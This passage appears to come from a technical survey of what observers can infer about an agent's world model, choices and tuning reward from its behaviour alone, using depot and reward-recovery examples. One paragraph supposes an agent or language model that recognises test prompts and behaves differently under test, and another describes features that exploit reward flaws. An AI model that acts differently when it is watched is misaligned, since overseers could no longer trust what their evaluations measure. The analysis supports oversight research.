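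Nayebi adds that even perfect knowledge of what each action does leaves some questions unanswered. Suppose the robot thinks that each of two keys opens a lock half the time. It may think that they work on the same occasions, or that one works exactly when the other does not. Each key's probability is the same in both cases, so these probabilities do not reveal what the robot thinks the second key would have done when it used the first.

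### Ranges instead of predictions

A wrapper that cannot predict an agent's choice may still be able to narrow down the possibilities. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) assumes that a world model guides the agent and derives bounds on its behaviour in environments where nobody has observed it.

A scheduling program sends each urgent parcel from one of two depots, and its goal is for parcels to arrive on time. The drivers decide whether to take the motorway, for reasons the program does not observe. The company then orders every driver to take it. We assume that the wrapper knows the program's goal, that the program's beliefs about past deliveries match the records, and that after the order the program picks the depot it thinks is more likely to deliver on time. We also assume that the extra traffic does not slow anyone down.

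The drivers who already took the motorway will do as well as before. Nobody has seen how the others would do there, so they could all be on time or all be late. This gives

$$P(\text{motorway, on time})\ \le\ P(\text{on time after the order})\ \le\ P(\text{motorway, on time})+P(\text{other roads}).$$

The table applies this to a northern depot and to two possible records for the southern one.

| Depot | Motorway, on time | Motorway, late | Other roads, on time | Other roads, late | On time before the order | On time after the order |
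|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 80% | 10% | 0% | 10% | 80% | 80–90% |
| South, first record | 40% | 30% | 15% | 15% | 55% | 40–70% |
| South, second record | 40% | 10% | 46% | 4% | 86% | 40–90% |

With the first record, the wrapper can predict that the program will keep using the northern depot, because even the worst case for the north is better than the best case for the south. It doesn't need to know why drivers choose the motorway or what the program thinks about their reasons.

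With the second record, the program has been using the southern depot, and the wrapper cannot tell whether it will continue. If the program believes that southern drivers took the motorway only when it was clear, it may expect the others to be late there and switch to the north. If it believes that the others avoided the motorway out of habit and are the better drivers, it may stay with the south. Both beliefs fit everything the program has done, so the wrapper could learn more from a week under the new order but not from more deliveries under the old rules.

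If no driver from either depot has ever taken the motorway, each range runs from 0 to 100% and is useless, and nothing in the program's past behaviour favours either choice. The same is true if the wrapper lacks information about what is about to change, or about whether the program has detected the change.

Stronger assumptions narrow the ranges. If the program believes that the drivers' reasons are unrelated to their punctuality, it will expect the southern drivers to be on time as often as those who already took the motorway (40 out of 50, or 80%). The figure for the north is 80 out of 90, or 89%, so the program should switch. The wrapper can now make a definite prediction, but only by assuming that the program holds this belief.

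### Comparing a model before and after tuning

People outside a company usually can't see the reward it used to tune a language model. But a wrapper that can get responses from the model both before and after tuning can try to infer the reward by comparing them. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this that needs only samples from the two models, not the probabilities they assign to their responses.

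In this method, a researcher collects one response from the tuned model and four from the original for each prompt, then trains a separate scoring network to pick out the tuned model's response from each set of five. The network gives each response a score, and softmax converts the scores into the probability that each response came from the tuned model.

A small example shows why the scores end up measuring reward. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, one polite and one blunt. The original model is polite 20% of the time and blunt 80%, and tuning changes this to 60% and 40%. Given one polite and one blunt response, one from each model, the network must predict which came from the tuned model. The probability that the tuned model is polite and the original blunt is $0.6\times0.8=0.48$, and the probability of the reverse is $0.4\times0.2=0.08$, so the odds are 6 to 1 that the polite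 response came from the tuned model. To match these odds, the network must score the polite response $\log6\approx1.79$ higher than the blunt one.

The odds of politeness over bluntness rose sixfold, because politeness became three times as common and bluntness half as common. If the company tuned the model by rewarding it while penalising movement away from the original, then by the reference-policy formula, the natural log of that increase, 1.79, is exactly the difference in reward between politeness and bluntness divided by $\beta$, the weight of the penalty. The wrapper may not know $\beta$.

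Beigi and colleagues prove that the scores are fixed except for one free constant per prompt, as in DPO. If the company's reward gave five extra points to every response to a prompt about cooking, the wrapper could not recover those points. They would matter to anyone comparing how well the model does on cooking and on medicine by the company's standards.

Scores measured against the original model also leave out whatever that model already did, as they would with any reference policy. If the original was always polite and tuning left this unchanged, politeness would add nothing to the scores, however much the company valued it.

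### How well the recovered rewards matched

To test the method, Beigi and colleagues tuned Llama 2 7B, a small open model, with each of five known rewards and then tried to recover them. For each reward, the recovered and true versions' rankings of responses correlated at 0.81 to 0.89, where 1 means perfect agreement. Both versions scored the same response higher in 84% to 88% of pairs. Increasing the number of prompts from 5,000 to 50,000 raised the correlation from 0.79 to 0.89, but doubling the number to 100,000 made no difference.

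A recovered reward could match the true one on most responses and still train a model badly, so they also used it to tune the original model again. GPT-4 then compared the new model's responses with those of the model tuned on the true reward. The new model came close to matching that model for all five rewards, winning between 45.8% and 49.2% of the comparisons, where 50% would mean the judge found no difference in quality.

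Someone who only wants to copy the tuned model can use an easier method. The table compares several methods by the true reward the resulting model earned and how often that model beat the tuned one.

| Model | True reward | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| original model | 2.15 | 18.2% |
| trained to imitate the tuned model's responses | 3.78 | 38.5% |
| trained on the recovered reward | 4.41 | 48.1% |
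| trained with DPO, preferring the tuned model's responses | 4.52 | 49.6% |
| tuned model | 4.55 | 50.0% |

DPO did slightly better than the recovered reward, as Beigi and colleagues expected, because it trains the policy directly. But a separate scoring network has the advantage that researchers can analyse how it produces its scores. Beigi and colleagues broke the scores down into contributions from simpler features and looked for features that were unusually active in responses known to exploit flaws in the company's reward. For a reward that favoured length, they found 22 such features, including ones for restating the same point and adding unnecessary caveats.

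This step needs more than behaviour. Someone has to supply between 100 and 500 examples of responses that score well for the wrong reasons, so they must already know roughly what those reasons are. The recovered reward does not distinguish padding from good explanations, because tuning encouraged both. The claim that the company wanted only the good explanations is a judgement about its intentions, of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption.

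The test conditions were also favourable to the method, because Beigi and colleagues had the exact model from which tuning began and had tuned it the way the formula assumes. A company may tune a model several times with different rewards and methods. The scores would then still describe the overall change in behaviour, but they might not match any reward the company used.

### Policies, storage and tests

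All of these results concern the policy. When Richens and colleagues write that an agent "contains" a world model, they mean that someone can calculate one from the agent's choices. They do not claim that the agent uses the model to plan, or that a particular part of the agent stores the number 30%. A wrapper could recover the same probability from an enormous table that listed the right first turn for every goal, although none of the table's entries would be a probability. Likewise, a recovered reward accounts for how tuning changed a model's responses, but the tuned model may contain nothing that calculates that reward.

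The results also assume that the agent acts the same way under test as it does otherwise. A request to make a door open at most three times in ten is unusual, so a robot could learn to recognise it as a test. If the robot bet during tests as though the door opened on 10% of pushes, but assumed 30% in its ordinary work, the wrapper would record 10%. The wrapper could catch this by pushing the door itself or by checking whether the robot's ordinary choices fit its bets. It can do neither if it has no other access to the world and sees the robot only during tests. A language model that recognises a researcher's prompts and answers them differently raises the same problem.

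| What the wrapper sees or controls | What it can recover | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| It sets goals about what really happens, and the agent pursues them competently | The transition probabilities of the agent's world, or the agent's beliefs about them if it acts well by its own model | Very rare events, what causes what within a single step, and what the agent would want without instructions |
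| It sets goals only about what the agent observes | Which histories the agent must keep apart in memory | Hidden states and how they change |
| It sets goals only about the next step | Which action the agent thinks more likely to succeed | How likely any action is to succeed |
| It knows the agent's goal and its beliefs about the old environment, and must predict its choices in a new one | A range for the value that the agent will give each option | The choice itself, whenever the ranges overlap |
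| It gets responses from a tuned language model and from the model before tuning | Differences in the tuning reward between responses to the same prompt | A constant for each prompt, the scale if the penalty's weight is unknown, and whatever the original model already favoured |
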